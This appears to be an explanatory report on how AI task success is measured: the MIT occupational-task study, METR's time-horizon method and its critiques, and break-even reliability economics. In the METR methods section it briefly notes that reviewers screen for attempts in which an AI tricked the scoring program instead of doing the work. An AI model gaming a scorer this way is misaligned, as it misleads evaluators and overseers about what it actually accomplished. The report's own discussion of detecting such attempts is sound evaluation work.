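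A rating of 7 or more comes close to showing that AI could substitute for a worker, though by a lenient standard. But the set-up makes the work easier than in an office. A paralegal has to find the right transcripts before summarising them, but the model gets everything it needs in one short prompt. The screening also removed tasks for which GPT-4 predicted little help from AI, so the success rates come from tasks more favourable to AI than human work as a whole. The researchers also suspect that occupations whose workers are hard to recruit may be harder to automate, which would make the averages too high.

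However, the study may understate what AI can do now, because its newest models are GPT-5 and others from the summer of 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. It is therefore more useful for showing the pattern of progress than for measuring current abilities.

### The results

Across all 41 models, including small and old ones, 60% of the answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% reached the quality of an average worker and 27% were superior. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, puts the share of at least minimally sufficient answers at about two thirds for the most capable models.

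With β at −0.27, the success rate falls by only six or seven percentage points when tasks take ten times as long. The best models of each period also improved on short and long tasks alike. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, their success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to just over 70%. The fitted curve implies a rise from about 67% to 77% on 10-minute tasks, and from 49% to 62% on 40-hour tasks. Failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task.

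A larger model brings a different kind of improvement from a newer one. Mertens and colleagues compared models above and below 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and models from 2025 with older ones. Some companies keep the size of their models secret, so the researchers had to place those by their apparent class. Their fitted curves give these success rates:

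| | Ten-minute task | Forty-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | 63% | 50% |
| Larger models | 73% | 55% |
| Models from before 2025 | 63% | 47% |
| Models from 2025 | 71% | 56% |

Increasing model size helps about twice as much on the short task as on the long one, while the newer models score eight or nine points higher on both. The researchers suggest that long tasks may require extra training in combining steps, which size alone doesn't provide. An employer with mostly long tasks may therefore benefit more from waiting for the next generation than from paying for the largest current model.

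AI's success rate varies more with the kind of work than with the length of the task. Of the 22 job families, legal work has the lowest success rate, 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair has the highest, 69.0%, though the latter figure covers only the written part of a repairer's job. By the fitted curve, a task would have to become about a thousand times as long for the success rate to fall by the same 19 points. Task length doesn't explain the low legal figure either, because construction tasks in the study take 12 hours on average, against 10 for legal ones, and AI succeeds on 68% of them. However, the legal figure is based on only 600 ratings, about 1% of the total.

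Success clearly falls as tasks get longer in half of the job families, most steeply in personal care and in architecture and engineering. There is no clear relationship in the other half, which includes legal work. Newer models bring similar gains in all but a few families. So AI is much better at some groups of tasks than at others, but in this period it improved on most groups at once rather than one after another.

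### Could single tasks still change suddenly?

Suppose AI's average success rate on a hundred 90-minute tasks rises from 60% to 70%. The rate may have risen by ten points on every task, or AI may have gone from always failing to always succeeding on ten tasks and stayed the same on the other ninety. The fitted curve looks the same in both cases, but in the second, the people who do those ten tasks face an abrupt change, or "crashing wave".

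Thompson, who directs the group, points out that, as with the paralegal's summaries, the failures behind the two-thirds success rate could be concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them. The ratings cannot show which, because participants saw only one answer from each model they rated, and nobody gave a model the same example repeatedly.

This weakens the most reassuring conclusion drawn from the study. Mertens told Murray that gradual change gives workers, companies and governments time to adapt. That is reasonable for a government, or for a large firm with thousands of different tasks, because sudden changes on single tasks average out. But an occupation has only about twenty tasks in O*NET, and two or three of them may take up most of a worker's week. If AI becomes able to do those tasks within a year, the worker has little time to adapt, even if the average across the economy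 rose by only eight points.

The comparison of job families rules out only the largest waves. It would have shown a jump from 30% to 90% across all of office administration while teaching did not change, but it would probably have missed the same jump in invoice checking alone.

### A doubling every 2.7 months

Mertens and colleagues also find that, at any fixed success rate, the length of task AI can do doubles every 2.7 months. METR had found a doubling every seven months on its software and research tasks, and possibly every four months in 2024. By these figures, AI appears to be improving faster on ordinary written work than on software. That would be odd, because the failure rate on the written work takes more than two years to halve, which is not especially fast.

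The explanation lies in the slope. To measure progress, the researchers add the model's release date to the curve:

log-odds of success = α + β · log10(task time) + δ · (release date)

When a task becomes twice as long, log10(task time) goes up by log10(2), or 0.301, and the log-odds fall by 0.301 times the size of β. The doubling time is how long AI progress takes to make up for that fall:

doubling time = |β| × log10(2) / monthly gain in log-odds

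For the best models, β is −0.308 and the log-odds rise by 0.411 a year, or 0.0343 a month. That gives 0.308 × 0.301 / 0.0343 = 2.7 months. With the steeper slope of −1.08 and the same yearly gain, the answer would be 9.5 months.

The slope therefore changes the doubling time by a factor of three and a half, even though AI improves equally fast on a given task. On a flat curve, doubling the task length lowers the success rate so little that a small improvement makes up for it. If length had no effect on success, the doubling time would be zero, however slow the progress.

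Over 15 months, AI's success rate on hour-and-a-half tasks rose by about ten percentage points, while the length of task at which it succeeds 60% of the time grew from 1.5 hours to around 70. Both results come from the same fitted curve. An employer with hour-and-a-half tasks would have noticed only that three answers in ten were unusable instead of four, a much smaller change than a headline about the 70 hours would suggest. The length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time never exceeded about five minutes in the whole period.

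Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this reason. Their results for stricter standards show that the measures can lead to opposite conclusions. For superior work, the doubling time is shorter than for minimally sufficient work, at 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes longer to halve, at 3.2 to 4.5 years. Their description of progress as even faster at the higher standards is therefore true only of the doubling times.

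METR might not calculate a doubling time for written work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR excludes a benchmark from the main analysis if, for more than half of the models, the log-odds of success fall by less than 0.25 with each doubling of task length. It considers the link between length and success too weak in those cases for a time horizon to mean much. On written work, the log-odds fall by about 0.08 per doubling, a third of that threshold.

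Running the same formula backwards gives the rate at which success on METR's tasks was rising. With a slope of −1.08, log-odds rise by 0.56 a year for a doubling every seven months and by 0.98 for a doubling every four months. AI was therefore improving faster on the software tasks than on the written tasks in the MIT study. If it succeeded half the time on a task, its success rate a year later would be 64% to 73% for a software task and 60% for a written one.

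Even so, at those rates, METR's figures imply that AI would need between four and a half and eight years to go from 10% to 90% success on a given task. METR's own estimate of the slope is steeper, about −2.0 on this scale, which would shorten that to between two and a half and just over four years. The gain in the MIT study implies nearly eleven years. These estimates extend trends that end in 2025 in a straight line, and the pace may have changed since. But they suggest that the two bodies of evidence disagree about whether AI takes a few years or a decade to master a typical task, and that "crashing" is a strong word for either pace.

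### Why is the curve so much steeper for METR's tasks?

Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, and the slope hardly changed, from −1.08 to −0.99. This suggests that the slope does not depend much on tasks that take a person only seconds, which AI almost never fails and which could pull up one end of the curve.

Pooling strong and weak models is another possible explanation for the flat slope, but the results don't support it. If each model has a steep curve, but in a different place, a single curve drawn through all of them is flatter. Yet when the researchers allowed for differences between models, the slope stayed at about −0.25, and also allowing for differences between occupations flattened it to −0.17.

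The task times could also be wrong, because participants estimated them, mostly after seeing the AI's answers. Random errors in these estimates would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by adding increasingly large errors to data with a true slope of −1.08. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the typical error reached a factor of 5.5. Participants would then commonly have estimated a two-hour task at 22 minutes or 11 hours, which is hard to believe of people who do the work.

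Errors in the ratings would have a similar effect. If one rating in five were wrong at random, a slope of −1.08 would look like roughly −0.65, and well over a third would have to be wrong to flatten it to −0.27. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause, because participants who passed all four attention checks produced the same slope as those who failed one. Differences of opinion about what a manager would accept could still explain part of the gap.

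The researchers put more weight on the nature of the work. METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, tend to have a definite right answer, and one wrong step can ruin the result. Mertens and colleagues show how this could produce a steep curve. They assume that a task needs a number of critical steps in a row, and that this number grows with the task's length as T^γ, where T is the time the task takes. They also assume that the number of steps a model completes before its first fatal mistake varies between attempts with a spread σ. The slope is then −γ/σ. It is steep if extra length brings many more steps that depend on one another, and flat if it mainly brings more material. An extra hour of debugging may add several dependent steps of reasoning, whereas an extra hour on a training plan may add three more sections, any of which could be mediocre without spoiling the others.

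METR found a similar contrast between its benchmarks. AI models' success depends heavily on task length in competitive programming but hardly at all in questions about videos, probably because a question about an hour-long film needs no more steps than one about a short clip. METR also acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most jobs are less well specified than its tasks and involve more contact with other people.

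How people set and check the work, though, seems to matter more than which occupation it belongs to. If software itself made the curve steep, computer jobs in the MIT study should have a steep curve too, but their slope is −0.29, almost the same as the average. METR's software has to run, while a participant in the MIT study reads an answer and judges whether a manager would be satisfied.

The MIT researchers also capped answers at 700 words to reduce the burden on participants. That is enough for three restaurant bills, but a specialist who spends a week on a leadership programme produces much more, and the model only had to describe the programme's design. So on the longest tasks, participants were rating something closer to an outline than to the finished work, and an outline leaves less room for mistakes. This would raise success on long tasks in particular and flatten the curve.

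Records of actual use partly support this. Anthropic (2026) had Claude estimate, from transcripts of its own work in November 2025, whether it had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. When companies' programs sent the requests, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. This fall is steeper than in the MIT study, although these requests also got a single answer with no chance to correct it. Nearly half of the requests concerned computing and mathematics, but given the slope for computer jobs in the MIT study, the subject alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

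In Claude's chat application, where people can break up long tasks and correct mistakes, the success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. Anthropic estimates that it would fall to 50% for tasks of about 19 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the companies' programs. Users also choose what to bring to Claude and may avoid long tasks they expect to fail, which may explain part of the difference. The same model's success rate can therefore fall quickly or slowly with task length, depending on who chooses the tasks and whether anyone corrects mistakes.

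## How long a task can AI complete, and what does the length tell us?

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because benchmark scores are hard to relate to anything outside the benchmark. A score of 80% on a coding test means little to someone who hasn't seen the test, but most people have some idea of what a skilled programmer can do in an hour. By November 2026, the best models had a time horizon of about one working week.

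Task length affects AI's success much more on METR's software tasks than on the written work in the MIT study, so it is more likely to be a useful measure of progress on the software tasks.

### How METR works out a time horizon

METR first pays skilled people to do each task and times them. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and a program scores the result. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of n times multiplied together). One very slow person distorts this less than an ordinary average. If three engineers fix a bug in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up after three hours, the task's length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes.

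The AI then attempts the same task, usually six times, starting from scratch each time. Software and human reviewers look for attempts in which the AI tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and METR rescores those.

The horizon is based on how long a task takes a person, not how long it takes the AI. When the AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that it can work alone for five hours. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Serial labour is work that people could not divide among themselves. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as one-hour tasks. Debugging a complex system is one long task if each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

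For each AI, METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = α − β · log2(t)

Here t is the task's length in minutes, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how far the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. The MIT study uses the same kind of curve, but with the opposite sign for β and length counted in factors of ten instead of doublings. At the horizon the log-odds are 0, so log2(t) = α/β.

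Take an invented AI with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, which is close to METR's own estimate. Since log2(60) is 5.91, α must be 0.6 × 5.91, or 3.54. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39. So log2(t) = (3.54 − 1.39) / 0.6, which is about 3.6, and t is about 12 minutes. The whole curve looks like this:

| Time a person needs | AI's success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
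| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

This AI has a one-hour horizon, but it fails about a third of half-hour tasks and completes nearly a quarter of four-hour ones, so the horizon is not a boundary between tasks it can and can't do. How much the higher success rates matter to an employer is a separate question about reliability.

METR also adjusts for tasks that resemble one another. If a suite has sixteen versions of one puzzle, an AI that can solve that kind of puzzle would get sixteen successes for a single skill. METR groups the tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so sixteen related tasks count as four.

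### Half of the tasks, or half of the attempts?

METR has an AI attempt each task repeatedly, so its results can show whether the AI's failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them, which the MIT ratings could not. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

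The same pattern holds across the whole data set. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs. In 83% of AI-task pairs, the AI either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. If length alone set the chance of success and each attempt were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. So a task's length leaves out a good deal of what makes it hard for an AI. A programmer who learns from experience which two-hour jobs a model can do will predict its success much better than the curve can.

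### The suite runs out of hard tasks

Most published horizons are based on the tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026. It has 228 tasks in 79 families, up from 170 tasks in the first version. They range from writing a function to training a machine-learning model, and the longest take a person about 30 hours. About four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get enough valid human times and used an expert's figure instead.

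The human data for long tasks is much weaker than that average suggests. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Timing several professionals on a two-day task is expensive, and some of them will fail. As models improved, their scores therefore came to depend on the tasks with the weakest human data.

Changing the suite also changed the measured horizons of the same models. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR switched to new testing software at the same time, but attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to chance. A horizon depends on the set of tasks as well as the AI, so it is worth checking that two horizons come from the same set before comparing them.

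When an AI succeeds on nearly every task, its time horizon, the task length at which its success curve crosses 50%, lies at the edge of the data or beyond it. METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts and recalculating the horizon for each sample. In the new suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Different results on one or two long tasks could move the figure a lot.

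In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on.

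By September METR was relying mostly on other kinds of evidence. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on an interview with Anthropic staff and the company's results on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) added a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and a test of conceptual argument. In November METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved them. A shortage of hard tasks makes an outside tester depend more on what the developer chooses to share, so it affects METR's independence as well as its precision.

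### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's replacement for its original task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

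With the longer tasks, METR could again estimate time horizons for the leading models. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were still growing exponentially.

The human times behind the working-week figure are mostly estimates. An expert can easily misjudge a project of this size by a factor of two, and estimators may tend to err in the same direction, so adding more tasks may not cancel the error. The figure is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra handles much longer software tasks than the models of 2025, but weaker evidence that the length is 40 hours rather than 20 or 80.

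METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs as possible tools for their own work. They considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a rating of "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if a design can pass the bar without being good enough for METR to use. If so, the ratings show progress on a task that AI still can't take over from people.

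The other task that *MIT Technology Review* described was scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse at it than people. This result is easier to interpret than the one for evaluation designs, because people did the same task. Calling the designs "not useful" is hard to interpret without knowing how many designs by human researchers would have passed the same panel.

One likely reason for the gap is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer immediately. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR's original suite also needed automatic scoring, so it consisted of the kind of work for which this training is most effective.

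OpenAI reported a similar gap that week. Its own records show that its models do worse on the real tasks employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of inflated claims about AI, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. There are few judgement tasks so far, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. The results support the claim that models do worse than people on some judgement-heavy research work, but they don't show how large the gap is or how fast it is closing.

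### Is every doubling the same gain?

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that the two rises are not equal gains in ability.

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount with every doubling of its length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the assumption with a flexible curve, f, that can bend but can't slope downwards:

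log-odds of success = α − β · f(log2(t))

They fitted f to the results of all 26 AIs at once. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task in METR's suite that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3. A model with a 3-minute horizon therefore needs only a little more ability to reach 30 minutes, but far more to get from there to 5 hours. The flat stretch inflates the growth in horizons, as in the MIT study, but only between 2 and 30 minutes.

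A flexible curve always fits old data at least as well as a straight line, so the fair test is how well it predicts results left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group using curves fitted to the other four. Their curves scored better than the straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the advantage came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves moved some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincide.

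So far, the correction has therefore mostly changed past estimates. It could matter more for the new, longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising evenly between a day and a month. Horizons could jump from one week to four while models barely improve if there is another flat stretch in that range, or stall while models improve fast if there is a steep one. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of each task's difficulty against its human time alongside the horizons, so that readers can see such stretches. The plot would be less informative if the human times were estimated, since a flat stretch might come from bad estimates.

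Their model also gives each AI an ability score, α, that does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than their own improved horizons were. METR's figures may therefore be sound measurements of ability in somewhat misleading units. For judging which of two models is better at this suite, METR's chart is nearly as good as the ability scores.

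### How wrong could the human times be?

METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked it to account for the small number of human attempts, the failed attempts, and the tasks whose length nobody measured. This widened the uncertainty intervals around models' time horizons by 14%, a modest change given that they already spanned a factor of four or more.

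That assumes the errors are random and partly cancel. But if METR's engineers were consistently faster or slower than typical ones, every task length would be off in the same direction. ErnestScribbler finds that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. A five-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours.

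Such an error has little effect on comparisons between models. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the ranking and the pace of growth stay the same. The pace of growth changed by less than 10% in all of the variations ErnestScribbler tried.

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look too short. In the invented example, the fourth engineer gave up on the bug after three hours, and METR's method excludes the attempt. If the engineer had finished in four hours, the geometric mean would have been 85 minutes instead of 60. Allowing for failures in METR's actual data raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

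In the other direction, METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long a professional would take in their ordinary work, because its contractors start with no knowledge of the project. A two-hour task would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, but someone who has worked on the same code for years might need much less. An employer who assumes that person would also need two hours will overrate the AI.

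ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and the horizons of the strongest models would be too low relative to weaker ones. Unlike a uniform error, this would distort the trend as well as the individual figures.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Critics such as Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR Graph* (2026), object most strongly that the tasks are unrealistic. METR designed them to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check. This is fair to both the people and the AI, but it leaves out much of what happens in a software company, where a programmer may have to find out what a colleague meant, follow the conventions of an old code base, or notice that a request is a mistake.

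METR accepts much of this and has some evidence for it. The agents it tested did worse on its messier tasks, and in a later study their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be something no team would want to maintain. Success on METR's chart is therefore a more lenient standard than substitution, which requires a result that somebody can use without redoing it.

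The suite's tasks are also close to what AI companies train their models to do. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks in the earlier suite fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and most of those were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs. A company could buy or generate practice material for both, get one or two more tasks right and lengthen its model's horizon considerably. shash42 does not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, and OpenAI has other reasons to want its coding models to be good at security and machine learning. But improvement on practised tasks poorly predicts improvement on others. The larger suite of January 2026 made the result depend less on single tasks, but the kind of work changed little.

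*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a rough check of horizons extrapolated from METR's chart against figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the internal horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

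Part of this gap may come from the method. METR did not measure the longer horizons. Naam's figures rely on a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the conversion could be inaccurate. Critics have also suggested that some of the employees' tasks were impossible. Still, errors in the human times change horizons by a factor of two or three, which is far too little to explain a factor of 33. The difference between test tasks and everyday tasks probably explains a large part of the gap.

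### From a horizon to a share of tasks

People have drawn large conclusions from METR's chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes technology optimists who cite it as proof that AGI is close, and chief executives who have changed their companies' strategies because AI might replace whole departments. The article also notes that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace.

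The horizon doesn't give the share of tasks AI can complete either, even within software. Suppose the invented AI with the one-hour horizon joins a team whose tasks are exactly like METR's. The team has 80 tasks that take 15 minutes each and 20 that take four hours each. Based on the table of success rates above, the AI would complete about 66 of the 100. In a second team with 20 short tasks and 80 long ones, it would complete about 34. To calculate the share from the horizon, we need to know how long the tasks are, and most occupations have no inventory of task lengths. O*NET lists what people do but not how long each piece of work takes.

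The conversion fails earlier outside software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an AI with a week-long horizon in one field might have a horizon of an hour or a few minutes in another. A law firm can't conclude from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week in software that the model could handle a paralegal's ten hours of indexing, or even a five-minute call to an upset client.

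Horizons can be used to rank systems on software and similar technical work. METR notes that the error bars for comparing two models are somewhat narrower than those on each model's own horizon, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. A software company choosing between a model with a two-hour horizon and one with a ten-hour horizon has good reason to try the ten-hour model first, but Hong's results at Epoch AI show that even the leading models can fall short of what an employer expects.

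## How reliable must AI be before it can replace a person on a task?

The reliability needed depends on the cost of checking the AI's work and the damage its mistakes do. An employer saves money by handing over a task once the AI, the checking and the failures together cost less than a person's work. In the example below, the success rate needed can be as low as 25% or as high as 96%.

### Where is the break-even point?

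Suppose a person does a task for $100 and an AI does it for $5 (all the prices are invented). Someone checks the AI's work for $20. If the check finds a failure, a person redoes the task for $100. A fifth of the failures get past the check, and each of those costs the firm $1,000. With a success rate of p, the average cost of a task is

5 + 20 + (1 − p) × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 25 + (1 − p) × 280

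At 70% success, a task costs $109 on average, so the firm should keep the person. At 80% it costs $81. The break-even point is about 73%.

Even at 80% reliability, a person redoes 16 of every hundred tasks, and the firm uses the AI's output on the other 84. All 84 count as substitution by the definition used here, but four contain mistakes that will cost the firm $1,000 each.

Changing one price at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

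| Change to the example | Success rate the AI needs |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| The check costs $5 instead of $20 | 68% |
| A hidden failure costs $100 | 25% |
| A hidden failure costs $10,000 | 96% |
| Half of the failures get past the check | 86% |
| Nobody checks | 90.5% |

Cheaper checks help only if they still find the failures. A second AI might do the check for $1, but if it missed three in five failures, the break-even point would rise to 85%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so a firm can't assume that the second AI will catch the first one's mistakes.

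The firm should stop checking once the success rate exceeds about 97%. Checking reduces the average cost of a failure by $720, from $1,000 to $280, but the firm pays $20 for it on every task. Above that rate, failures are so rare that checking costs more than it saves.

GDPval provides a more realistic case, in which a professional takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's attempt. If the reviewer catches every failure, trying the AI first saves the professional time at any success rate above 27%. If one failure in five got through and did damage worth ten times the professional's work, the AI would need a 74% success rate to be worth trying first.

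A firm can use its payroll records to find the cost of checking and redoing work, but the cost of a hidden failure is much harder to know beforehand. Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The break-even point depends heavily on the cost of such mistakes.

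### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an AI succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but the chance that it succeeds all eight times is 43% (0.9⁸). Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k tries as pass@k, and the chance of succeeding on all k tries as pass^k.

A mathematician with proof-checking software can let an AI try a hundred times and keep a proof that passes, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An airline can't process a refund eight ways and keep the best one, so τ-bench, a test that simulates this kind of customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single try but succeeded on all eight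 tries only 25% of the time.

That drop would have been much larger if GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, because it would then have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of them. GPT-4o must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

The 43% in the first example is therefore probably too low for a real AI with a 90% success rate. An AI that always succeeds on 85 out of 100 tasks, half the time on ten and never on five also has a 90% success rate, but it gets about 85% of the tasks right eight times in a row.

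METR's software tests show the same concentration of failures. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data that found time horizons become 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter if an AI must succeed on all four runs, so a five-hour horizon would shrink to a little over two hours. If a task's length alone set the chance of success, the horizon would become about seven times shorter, using the slope from the one-hour example in the previous section.

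### From a 50% horizon to 80% and 99%

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate, so they need to know how much shorter tasks must be before an AI succeeds on nearly all of them. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule. In this model, an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. If h is the 50% horizon and t the length of the task,

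success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An AI with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Solving the formula for t gives a horizon of h × ln(p) / ln(0.5) at success rate p. The 80% horizon is about 0.32h, the 90% horizon 0.15h and the 99% horizon h/69. By this rule, an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

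Ord suggested that the pattern arises because the tasks have many steps, and failing any one of them ruins the result. If so, AI agents are also poor at recovering from their mistakes.

METR publishes 80% horizons as well, so they provide a test of the model:

| AI | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR | 80% horizon, Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
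| Claude Opus 4.5 (first estimate) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | 3.9 hours |

The model somewhat overestimated 80% horizons from the start. It implies that they are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found them to be four to six times shorter. For the two Opus models, it overestimates the 80% horizon by a factor of more than three.

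Part of this discrepancy arises because METR calculates the 80% horizon from a curve with only two parameters, fitted to each AI's results, rather than measuring it separately. As METR acknowledges, an AI that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. In a March note, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, which reduced the ratio between them from about eleven to a little over four. Those failures matter to a firm that gives the AI many five-minute tasks, but they are weak evidence of how it does on tasks of an hour or two.

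### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026 after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It adds one parameter, k:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

Setting k = 1 gives Ord's original model. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI, mostly around 0.6. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an AI with a k below 1 does better than the original model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

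The choice of curve matters much more at 99% than at 80%. For an invented AI with a 10-hour horizon, the three curves give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 2 hours | 3 minutes |

The estimated time horizons differ by at most about a factor of two at 80% reliability, but at 99% the longest is 17 times the shortest. Ord reports a 20-fold difference at 99% between the Weibull and METR's curve when both are fitted to the real data. METR's curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull a little more plausible in principle and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

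Choosing between a constant failure rate and METR's curve makes little difference to how AIs rank. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both to a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two methods ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size.

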